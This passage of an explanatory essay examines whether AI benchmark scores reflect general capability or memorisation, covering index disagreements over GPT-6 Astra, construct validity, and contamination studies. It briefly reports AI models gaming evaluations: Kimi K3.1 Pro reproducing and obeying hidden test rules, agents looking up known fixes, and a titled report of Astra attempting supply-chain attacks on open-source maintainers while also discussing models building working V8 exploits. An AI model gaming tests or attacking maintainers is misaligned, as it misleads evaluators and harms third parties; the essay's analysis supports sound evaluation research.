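One number predicts the actual scores well, which it could not do if the benchmarks were unrelated, but it does not capture all the variation in scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the index's newer benchmarks, in which the first component explains only about half the variance. These benchmarks are much more varied than Krakauer's five, and include video questions and tasks in which a model operates a computer. The component's largest weights are all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. The exact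 share of variance is uncertain because many models had not taken many of the tests, and the author filled the gaps using the scores of similar models.

The second component has positive weights on office and computer tasks, and negative weights on video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The component is only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on models that carry out tasks, especially in programming. It suggests that a developer can change some scores without changing the rest.

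Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale. Lee reports that Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The mathematics score means that Astra did as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect of a model with an overall capability of 170.

### The disagreement over GPT-6 Astra

If scores track one capability, two careful indexes should rank models in much the same way. But two indexes disagreed about Astra when OpenAI announced it on 3 September 2026. Astra topped Epoch AI's index, but it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, level with the older Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1, according to a passage that Willison quoted that day. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 also scored higher than Astra on that index.

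The next day Artificial Analysis (2026) released a revised index. It dropped GPQA Diamond, which was saturated, and added two tests of professional work. It also corrected errors in an answer key and raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%. Astra was now four points above Sol, though still behind Fable 5.1. Within days Artificial Analysis revised the index again, adding a harder set of command-line tasks and replacing a banking test with one on business workflows. It reported that Astra and Fable 5.1 now tied at 53, while Sol had 47. All the scores fell because the tests were harder.

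Changes to the tests and the grading took Astra's lead over Sol from nothing to six points in under a week. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows where much of the lead came from. Astra scored 59% on the new command-line tasks and Sol 40%, and on the business workflows they scored 69% and 60%. Astra did worse than Sol on another test of office work, which was already in the index. Artificial Analysis had planned the changes for a later version and wrote that each one "stands on its own merits". That may well be true, but a different set of equally reasonable changes could have favoured Sol.

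Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI also changed several benchmark results in its own announcement after publishing it. Epoch AI's index draws partly on developers' reports, so such revisions can affect it, although Epoch AI also runs tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards.

The episode is stronger evidence against fine rankings than against a general capability. On Epoch AI's scale the three models were within four points of one another, and all were at least 12 points above GPT-5. Differences in specialised skills are small compared with the gap between GPT-5 and Astra, but they can easily reverse the order of Astra and Fable 5.1, so the choice of tests decides which ranks higher. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its index, which weights office work, coding, science, and general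 knowledge and reasoning at a quarter each. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, one point ahead of Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that by November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped Epoch AI's index.

### One ability or many

Statistics on finished models can't show why the scores move together. Patel's side of the interview with Chollet supplies a possible reason. Besides arguing that people need drilling too, Patel held that larger models gain a wider ability to learn, and gave Gemini 1.5's translation of a rare language as evidence. He remarked that he himself couldn't learn to form Spanish sentences from a dictionary. (Gemini had a grammar book as well, so this was not quite a fair contest.)

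He also brought up grokking. A network learning clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, may at first memorise the sums in its training data and fail on all others. If training continues long enough, it starts to get new sums right. Chollet explained this as compression. A short rule takes less room than a long list of answers and tends to carry over to new cases. Patel extended the idea to many skills, saying that a network with limited room should do best by storing methods that serve several skills at once, and that this might be what people call fluid intelligence. Chollet agreed that larger models learn from fewer examples, because they have more reusable pieces of programs to build on, but said that this helps only when the new material resembles the old.

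This makes a general capability plausible, because a method that serves many skills would raise many scores together. It doesn't show how many skills share a method. Grokking on clock arithmetic involves a single narrow task, and Patel extrapolated from it to many skills. Chollet's main counter-evidence, the models' failure on his original ARC puzzles, has since become much weaker.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, a model has many abilities that each take separate work, and developers do all that work because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on computer tasks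 didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI finds stronger evidence in the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, but notes that this training might also improve performance on other tasks.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson took a position between the two in 1916, arguing against Spearman that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and every test uses 70 of them, picked at random. Two tests will share about 49, and their scores will correlate at about 49/70, or 0.7. This is close to the average correlation that Ilić and Gignac found among models, and it doesn't require a single general ability. For many practical purposes, it hardly matters whether a model has one general ability or many small ones, because a model with most of the 100 skills would do well on almost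 any test that draws on them, but it does matter for tasks that need a skill outside the 100.

That is why Ilić and Gignac would not call their factor intelligence. They left open whether it reflects "artificial general achievement", meaning broad knowledge and skill that models acquired through training. Chollet's lookup tables show how achievement alone could produce a general factor. If many developers each filled tables for the same 12 games, and the richer ones bought more entries for every game, scores would correlate strongly across the games, but none of the tables would help with a thirteenth.

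Ilić and Gignac discuss a test that could distinguish general intelligence from narrow fixes. After IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed giving such machines a new set of IQ tests written by experts. At the first level, developers could add data and methods to suit the tests. At the second, the machine could use only what it already had, and only success at this level would count as intelligence. Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models may partly meet the second standard, because developers know they should not train on benchmark questions. This depends on developers following that rule, and the rule still allows them to train models on the type of task being tested.

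Epoch AI proposes a similar test for the common factor. Researchers would find a benchmark that measures something unusual and hasn't leaked into training data, then see whether models' scores on it follow that factor. But outsiders can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model without access to its training data.

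## The case that a score proves neither without validation

Chollet and his opponents both treat a score as a sign of either stored skill or general capability. A third group of researchers objects that nobody knows what a score indicates until someone has validated the test. Psychologists have expected this of their own tests since the 1950s, because they study traits such as openness to experience, which nobody can measure directly like height.

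### Four checks on a school mathematics test

The classroom problem that Patel read to Chollet comes from GSM8K, a set of more than eight thousand school word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to show what evidence would justify concluding that a model that solves these problems can reason mathematically.

Content validity is the degree to which a benchmark's questions cover the important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. GSM8K covers basic arithmetic in everyday settings but leaves out proof and most other mathematics. It also tests skills besides reasoning, since a model that reasons well can still get a problem wrong if it misreads a sentence or multiplies incorrectly. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator to reduce arithmetic errors. Bean and colleagues suggest letting every model answer with an expression, such as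 30 − 6 − 10 − 3, for the scoring program to work out. They also suggest rating how much reading and reasoning each problem demands, as the ADeLe project's ability profiles do.

A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they agree less with tests of different abilities. In Ilić and Gignac's table, GSM8K correlates strongly with the test of algebra and statistics, which is good convergence, but almost as strongly with European history. The algebra test discriminates even less, because it correlates exactly as strongly with history as with GSM8K. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that in such a case we have no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability, as opposed to a general tendency to do well on benchmarks.

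Someone who believes in a general capability can accept this and say the only mistake is naming the test after a subject. So the correlations that support a general factor are also a reason not to treat GSM8K as a measure of mathematics in particular.

Predictive validity is the degree to which scores predict performance on other tasks. To check it for GSM8K, a researcher might have twenty models fill in household tax returns and see whether the models with higher GSM8K scores make fewer mistakes. Correlations between benchmarks can't replace this test, because the benchmarks may share a flaw.

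Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics questions, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are less satisfied with using those scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

GSM8K is better than most benchmarks. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then filled in a questionnaire about how the makers of each benchmark defined, built, scored and interpreted it, and nearly every paper had at least one weakness.

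About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks used a widely accepted one. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. In 12%, all the questions came from data chosen for convenience, which can bias a test in ways its makers don't notice. For example, if the questions come from an exam that forbids calculators, the examiners will have chosen numbers that are easy to work with, so the score is weak evidence of how a model handles harder ones. Only 16% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity.

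The review shows how seldom researchers check their tests, but it does not show that the tests are bad. A benchmark can measure the right thing even if its makers never discuss whether it does. The experts' judgements are also fairly rough. When two of them reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### A museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that some benchmarks could not pass such checks even if their makers were careful. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots, a room for things that tickle, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads back outside.

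Raji and colleagues examine ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks meant to test general language understanding. ImageNet's makers took its categories from an existing database of English words, and 45% of its pictures came from the United States, against about 1% from China. GLUE's makers asked colleagues for ideas, received 30, and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing, format and whether models still had room to improve. They did not start from a theory of what understanding a language involves. Raji and colleagues accept that a system with a good GLUE score can handle all the tasks in GLUE, but deny that this amounts to general language understanding.

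Like a poll, a benchmark is a sample. Pollsters can learn about a whole country from a thousand voters because they can start from a list of voters and choose at random, but nobody has a list of all the uses of language from which to choose test questions. Miller's error bars don't solve this problem, since they don't measure whether the pool of possible questions represents the ability.

A broader benchmark is less likely to miss a weakness, even if it can never be complete, so Raji and colleagues go too far when they also say that broadening a benchmark would not help. They think benchmarks are useful for concrete, limited tasks. For broader abilities they recommend other methods, such as analysing a system's errors or building test items systematically, one aspect of the problem at a time.

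### Exams written for people

Riemer and Peter's doubt about the bar exam applies to any exam whose validity rests on evidence about people. In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (2023), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects, like Chollet, that examiners assume a candidate can't have memorised the relevant material. She adds that they assume someone who answers a question correctly could answer a very similar one. Mitchell tested the second assumption on ChatGPT, which a business professor had given an A+ for an exam answer. When she asked it a differently worded question about the same concept, its reply was incoherent.

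Chollet says what the scores reflect, whereas Mitchell concludes that we need control experiments to find out. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an account of her 2025 keynote lecture, her model for such experiments is research on animals and babies. Clever Hans, a horse in Germany, answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, and a commission in 1904 declared the ability genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later found that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight, because the horse had been reading people's faces.

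Mitchell's other example is a 2007 study in which psychologists showed babies a puppet that helped another up a hill and one that pushed it down. The babies nearly always reached for the helper. A second group of researchers noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When they made it bounce in both kinds of scene, the preference disappeared. The original researchers responded with new experiments, and in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Mitchell thinks AI researchers rarely test one another's results in a similar way. Her own group has since tried to do so for puzzle-solving models.

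Mitchell wrote in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that benchmark performance "rarely predicts" what a system can do in the real world. The essay supports this claim about predictive validity with examples of failure but doesn't count how often benchmarks predict well, so the claim needs more evidence by Mitchell's own standards.

### Practice and prediction

A valid test can stop being valid once people train for it. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, points out that coaching raises people's IQ scores but makes the tests worse at predicting their performance on other tasks. Fodor expects a larger effect for language models, because developers can adapt a model's design and training data to a test much more thoroughly than a tutor can prepare a pupil. If so, scores will rise faster than ability, especially on the tests developers care about most.

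Fodor also examines individual benchmarks, such as the science test GPQA. Human experts did four times as well as non-experts on its harder questions, but only twice as well on the easier ones. Models scored about the same on both sets. Fodor takes this as a sign that models answer differently from people and perhaps rely on superficial cues. But we would also expect this pattern from a model with very wide knowledge, which could recall facts that few people know as easily as any others.

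Fodor objects that a FrontierMath problem may require insight from a person but not from a model, and that a grader who sees only the final number can't tell whether the model used any. A higher score on the same test doesn't answer this objection. Proofs that a program checks step by step answer part of it, because a lucky guess gets no credit. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions on FrontierMath Erdős are proofs of this kind. In February 2025, when reasoning models were new, Fodor doubted that they could learn the underlying structure of problems. Checked proofs that settle open questions are better evidence against that doubt than any record score on a benchmark.

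### Breadth is not enough

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that success on benchmarks, even across many tasks, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. They were replying to a 2026 essay in *Nature* which argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. Their argument also applies to the possible defense that flaws in single tests hardly matter when models do well on so many. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is one of the best-known critics of claims that AI has reached general intelligence.

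Proponents of this view argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In the 1960s psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds succeeded with photographs they had never seen, but few would credit them with flexible reasoning. In a more recent experiment, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. But where the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident verdicts, a difference that a benchmark counting only matching verdicts would have missed.

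The argument is harder to sustain because they endorse Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that standard, only the width of the range matters, not the process that produces the success. They also cite modest economic gains from AI, but cost, regulation or habit may keep firms from profiting quickly from a capable system. They say that AI proofs of open problems in mathematics mostly recombine known techniques and that some of the problems were merely obscure, but models have since proved much harder theorems.

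A score alone still proves neither general intelligence nor narrow preparation, but it can be strong evidence of general intelligence if narrow preparation would rarely produce it. Suppose a generally intelligent model would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and a narrowly prepared one 90% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds of general intelligence by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which barely changes them. If the narrowly prepared model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 19. Even a long list of high scores is weak evidence if narrow preparation could have produced all of them. The dispute is therefore about how well narrow preparation works, which a score doesn't show.

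### Separating scores from capabilities

Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, tries to estimate capabilities statistically from the scores of 4,395 downloadable models on 19 multiple-choice tasks, including counting objects, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of items as people swap them. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounts for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. Larger models have higher values on this factor, and Kearns suspects that it mostly reflects model size.

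The alternative model first rescales the scores. If *s* is a score and *c* the score expected from guessing, the rescaled score is, apart from a shift and a change of units,

log[(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *s*)]

On a task with two options, 75% becomes 0, 85% becomes 0.85 and 95% becomes 2.20, so a gain near the top counts for more. The model then makes each capability depend partly on the number of parameters, *n*:

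capability = *w* · log *n* + remainder

rescaled score = Σ (loading · capability) + error

The error term, like the test-specific part in ordinary factor analysis, absorbs quirks such as confusing instructions.

With these changes, Kearns finds three sizeable factors, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Simple counting and table reading depend most on the first factor, sarcasm and causal judgement on the second, and long sequences of steps on the third. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by size.

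The results don't quite support that. When Kearns rescaled the scores without adjusting for size, the factors had almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling broke up the dominant factor, not the adjustment for size. When Kearns subtracted the best-fitting effect of size from every task, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

### Imperfect measures can still be useful

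The same thesis contains good evidence for the main reply to this argument, that a flawed measure can still rank models and predict what they will do. Kearns left out each task in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the relationship between those estimates and the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task, and used it to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. A simpler method, based on principal components, had an error of 1.47, which is not significantly worse. With either method, then, scores on some tasks help predict scores on another. But all 19 tasks are multiple-choice questions from one collection, so these results don't show that the scores predict performance on practical work such as preparing tax returns.

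Kearns adds that many flawed tests of mathematics should together give a better estimate than any one of them. How much better depends on whether they share their flaws. If each test's error has variance *v*, and the errors correlate at *r*, the error in the average of *k* tests has variance

*v* · [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*]

Averaging ten tests with unrelated errors cuts the error variance to a tenth of a single test's. If the errors correlate at 0.5, averaging ten tests cuts it only to 55%, and no number of tests can bring it below half. Badly worded questions cause mostly unrelated errors, but test questions leaked onto the public web can inflate scores on many tests at once.

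Rankings are more robust than scores. If leaked questions add ten points to every model's score, the order stays the same. The leak distorts the order only if some models gain more than others. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but not beyond repair, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The order may be enough for a buyer choosing between two models, but a claim that a model can reason needs the further evidence that Bean and colleagues ask for.

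The three views differ on what researchers should find when they look beyond the score. The table simplifies each view, and Chollet's recent position is milder than the one in the first column.

| | Scores show memorised skill and targeted fixes | Scores track a general capability | A score proves neither without validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Scores drop sharply on fresh questions | Scores drop a little, and the ranking holds | The drop varies by benchmark, so each needs its own check |
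| Altered questions | Models repeat the familiar answer | Stronger models cope with most changes | Models with equal scores may cope very differently |
| Targeted training | Gains stay close to the practised tasks | Gains spread to other tasks | Scores rise more than ability, and the test predicts less |
| Novel tasks | Models fail until developers prepare them | Success matches the model's other scores | Old scores predict success on some new tasks only |
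| Outside work | Models do well only where work resembles training | Better scores mean better work | The link differs by job, and someone must measure it |

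## Whether models have seen the test questions

In most comparisons, scores fall by 0 to 16 percentage points when models are given new questions of the same kind, and the strongest models keep most of their scores. If high scores came mainly from memorised test questions, they should collapse on the new ones. But a few models have memorised almost entire tests, and some drops are hard to interpret because the new questions may also be harder.

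### What can leak

GSM8K's problems and answers are on the public web, so pre-training data can easily include exact copies of them. It can also include paraphrases or translations, such as a forum post that repeats a problem with different names. Sometimes the data contains only the answer. If a programming benchmark task is to fix an old bug, for example, the data may include the repaired program, or release notes describing the repair, but not the benchmark itself.

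A model with tools can also look up the answer during the test, even if its training data didn't include the test questions. Cursor, which makes programming software, warns that an agent with open access can find the known fix for a bug in a public project. Testers can block internet access and remove the project's history, or read the log afterwards to see where the answer came from.

Training on the test task, without the questions themselves, can raise scores too, but it isn't contamination.

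### How researchers look for leaks

Anyone with the training data can search it for the test questions. Software checks whether each run of, say, 13 consecutive tokens in a question also appears in the training data. The tester then compares scores on questions with many matches and questions with few. *HRM-Text* (2026) applies this method to a small language model, counting questions with less than 20% overlap as clean and those with at least 80% as dirty. On the reading test DROP, the model still scored 81.1 on 5,904 clean questions. The method misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders can rarely use it because few developers publish their training data.

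Another sign is that the model gives the original wording an unusually high probability. To measure this, the tester adds up the log probability of each token in the text and divides by the number of characters. Text from the training data tends to score higher, but so does any text with predictable phrasing.

A model's preference for the published order of the questions is harder to explain unless it has seen the test. Suppose a tester measures the probability the model assigns to a whole test file in its published order and in 99 random shuffles. If the published order is arbitrary and the model has never seen the file, that order has only a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable. This check misses questions that the model read individually, outside the file. Singh (2026) notes in *LeakScale* that post-training can also hide signs of exposure.

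A tester can also give a model part of a question and see whether it produces the rest. If the model continues with a long, exact match, that is strong evidence that the question was in its training data. If it doesn't, that proves little, since a model may have learned an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

The remaining methods compare a model's scores on old and new questions. The new questions can be ones written after the model's training data ended, or a new test made to match the old one as closely as possible. Both methods can detect leaks of any form, but if the new questions are harder, the drop in score can look like evidence of a leak.

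### A twin for GSM8K

Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, the best-known twin, in 2024. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators read three GSM8K problems and then, without help from a language model, wrote new ones that took the same number of steps. Other annotators solved each problem independently, and Scale AI discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. Zhang and colleagues kept 1,205 of them, chosen so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

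They then used people to test whether GSM1k matched GSM8K. Annotators who tried to pick out one GSM1k problem from a set with four GSM8K problems succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k was probably no harder.

Models scored up to about 8 points lower on GSM1k, a new test modeled on GSM8K, than on GSM8K itself. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about equally well on both tests. By Miller's formula, a score of 80% on GSM1k's 1,205 problems has a margin of error of 2.3 points either way, so gaps of a point or two could be due to chance. Even models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still got more than half of the problems right.

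The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

Leaks don't fully explain the gaps either. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model, Math-Shepherd, had one of the largest gaps although it gave the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with rewards for individual reasoning steps, which may have passed on GSM8K's solutions indirectly. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but almost no gap. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that a gap could also arise because the tests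 are imperfectly matched or because a model has adapted to GSM8K's style.

By late 2024, GSM1k had become too easy to reveal much. Scale AI's *Math* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 96.6% on the test and GPT-4o at 95.7%. Scale AI retired that leaderboard in January 2025 and has since made the problems public on its dataset page, *gsm1k*, so newer models may have been trained on them.

GSM1k is good evidence that the leading models of 2024 had not simply memorised GSM8K's answers. It is much weaker evidence against Chollet's idea of stored templates, because a template would work just as well on a new problem of the same kind.

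### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the program so that it passes hidden tests. Programmers had already fixed all the bugs, so the solutions were public from the start.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, citing faulty tests and contamination (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the older model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions, so a model that fixes the bug but gives the function another name fails.

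Faulty tasks and leaked answers make each other worse. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If a model could pass none of them without knowing the answer, the highest possible score without leaked answers would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, and beyond that point a developer could gain more from leaked answers than from improving a model's programming. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an option called "edit_only" in the web framework Django, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added it in about version 4.1.

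OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had seen the tasks by giving GPT-5 the answers and having it question each model for up to 15 turns per task. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answers away. All three models reproduced fixes or details of the task text for some tasks. Gemini could reproduce the bug report and the fix from a task's identification number alone. OpenAI presents these as examples and doesn't estimate how many tasks each model had seen.

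In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models have already seen the test questions. Human experts showed each bug report to a model a little at a time and noted when it produced details they hadn't yet revealed. Every model tested showed clear signs of a leak on more than 65% of tasks, and recalled the actual fix or the tests on more than 18%.

Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions (QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordering the code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, 14.4 points, but that was on 300 tasks chosen because they showed the strongest signs of leakage. The new names caused most of the decline, and rewording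 the bug reports made almost no difference.

To test whether the disguise simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. But that is only 19 tasks, and a drop in the same proportion as on the old benchmark would have been four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The number of actions the model took is more convincing evidence, because the disguise increased it by 76% on the old tasks but only 8% on the new ones.

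But memorised answers don't account for all of the lost score. A programmer who knows Django well would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it, and we would normally call that knowledge expertise.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its probe found fewer and less serious leaks there. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

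### From 100% to 39% on ExploitBench

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. According to Epoch AI, its 41 flaws are all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and all already had patches. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) scores attacks on a scale from reaching the faulty code to taking full control.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Because the models' training data might have included information about these flaws, OpenAI used 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026 to build another version. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version and Sol scored 5.5%.

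The new test is also harder, so the 61-point drop shouldn't be attributed to leaked answers alone. The test counts only attacks that let the attacker run any code they like, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow this, so a score of 100% may be impossible. Partial credit on the old test may explain much of Sol's drop but probably not Astra's, since a perfect score there should mean Astra earned full credit every time.

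The number of attempts may matter more for Astra. The original score combines a model's results from five attempts at each flaw, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket. The new scores appear to be averages over attempts, because a count of successes out of 20 would give a multiple of 5%. If Astra had a 39% chance of success on every attempt at every flaw, it would succeed at least once in five attempts 92% of the time. Its failures probably cluster on the hardest flaws, so five attempts would help less than this, but the change in scoring could still account for a large part of the drop.

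Astra had some exposure to known flaws. Socket reports that in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead recalled a different known one. To measure how much exposure helped, OpenAI would have to score the models on the old flaws under the new rules. Astra's lead over Sol did not depend on old flaws, since it grew from 21.5 points to 33.5 on the new test. The new lead is 27.5 points if we use the 11.5% that Sol scored when allowed to work longer. Astra also found and exploited two flaws during the new test that nobody had reported, so it can't have read about them in training.

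### How much a leak is worth

Researchers can measure how leaked test questions affect scores by adding the questions to the training data themselves. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text to which they had added between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH's 5,000 competition problems with their solutions. Up to 10 copies had almost no effect on scores, but at around 100 copies scores jumped to the maximum. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models got almost none of them right.

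More training on fresh text weakened the effect. Making the models choose their tokens more randomly also weakened it, because one wrong token can keep a model from reciting the rest of a solution correctly. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that the effect faded similarly with further training, although questions repeated 144 times still had a detectable effect when training ended.

These results don't apply directly to leading models. The largest model in the MATH experiment had 344 million parameters and could hardly solve competition problems, so it could only recite memorized answers. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies of the test questions.

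Leaks late in training can raise scores with far fewer copies. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model with about 7 billion parameters, which researchers trained on 10,000 ordinary worked examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. A version trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples averaged 61.2%.

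Singh separated the effect of a leaked answer from the effect of ability. Each of 2,048 tasks offered four values to complete a program or a database query, and only a private list showed which was correct, so a model that hadn't seen the list could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model on opposite halves of the list, then compared them on the same tasks. Training on the answers raised scores 3.2 to 10.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing.

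The gain was almost the same when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points of it remained after deeper changes to their structure. Schaeffer and colleagues' small models lost the whole gain when the wording changed, but they had to recite whole solutions, while Singh's larger models only had to remember one value. Rewording a test therefore doesn't reliably remove the effect of a leak. The size of the gain depends on Singh's choices, such as repeating each record 32 times and applying the training at less than half strength, so it shouldn't be used to correct real scores.

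### Differences between developers

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four pre-trained models some solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the answers. It even reproduced a typing error, "examble", from the programming benchmark HumanEval. It wrote out 96% of HumanEval, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9%.

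The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced question wrong. DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points, Tencent's 1.3, Xiaomi's 5.0 and Baidu's 16.6. Baidu's model fell from first to last of the four.

This correction is too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. The published figures allow a fairer comparison, based on accuracy on the questions that Baidu's model did not reproduce.

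| Benchmark | Questions reproduced | Original score | Score with those marked wrong | Accuracy on the remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | about 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

By these figures, the leak raised scores by about 5 points on GSM8K and very little on the other two. That estimate is probably too low, because a model that can recite 80% of a test was most likely trained on the remaining questions as well. Only a closely matched test kept out of the training data, such as GSM1k, could show how good the model is at school mathematics.

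The same researchers found signs of a different leak in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its output included rules from the hidden tests on 9 of 63 command-line tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, the list included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. A musician could roughly guess those ranges, but guessing less easily explains an earlier finding by Schaeffer and Räuker. Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after they had edited the task to contradict it.

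Results on less familiar tests also vary by developer. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3 scored about as well as GPT-5.6 on coding but about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6 on LatchBio's own biology tests. Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, may have prepared the model for well-known benchmarks. But the two sets of tests cover different subjects, so the model could equally be better at programming than at biology.

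### Rankings on fresh questions

Researchers made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures, by repeating the original procedures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order.

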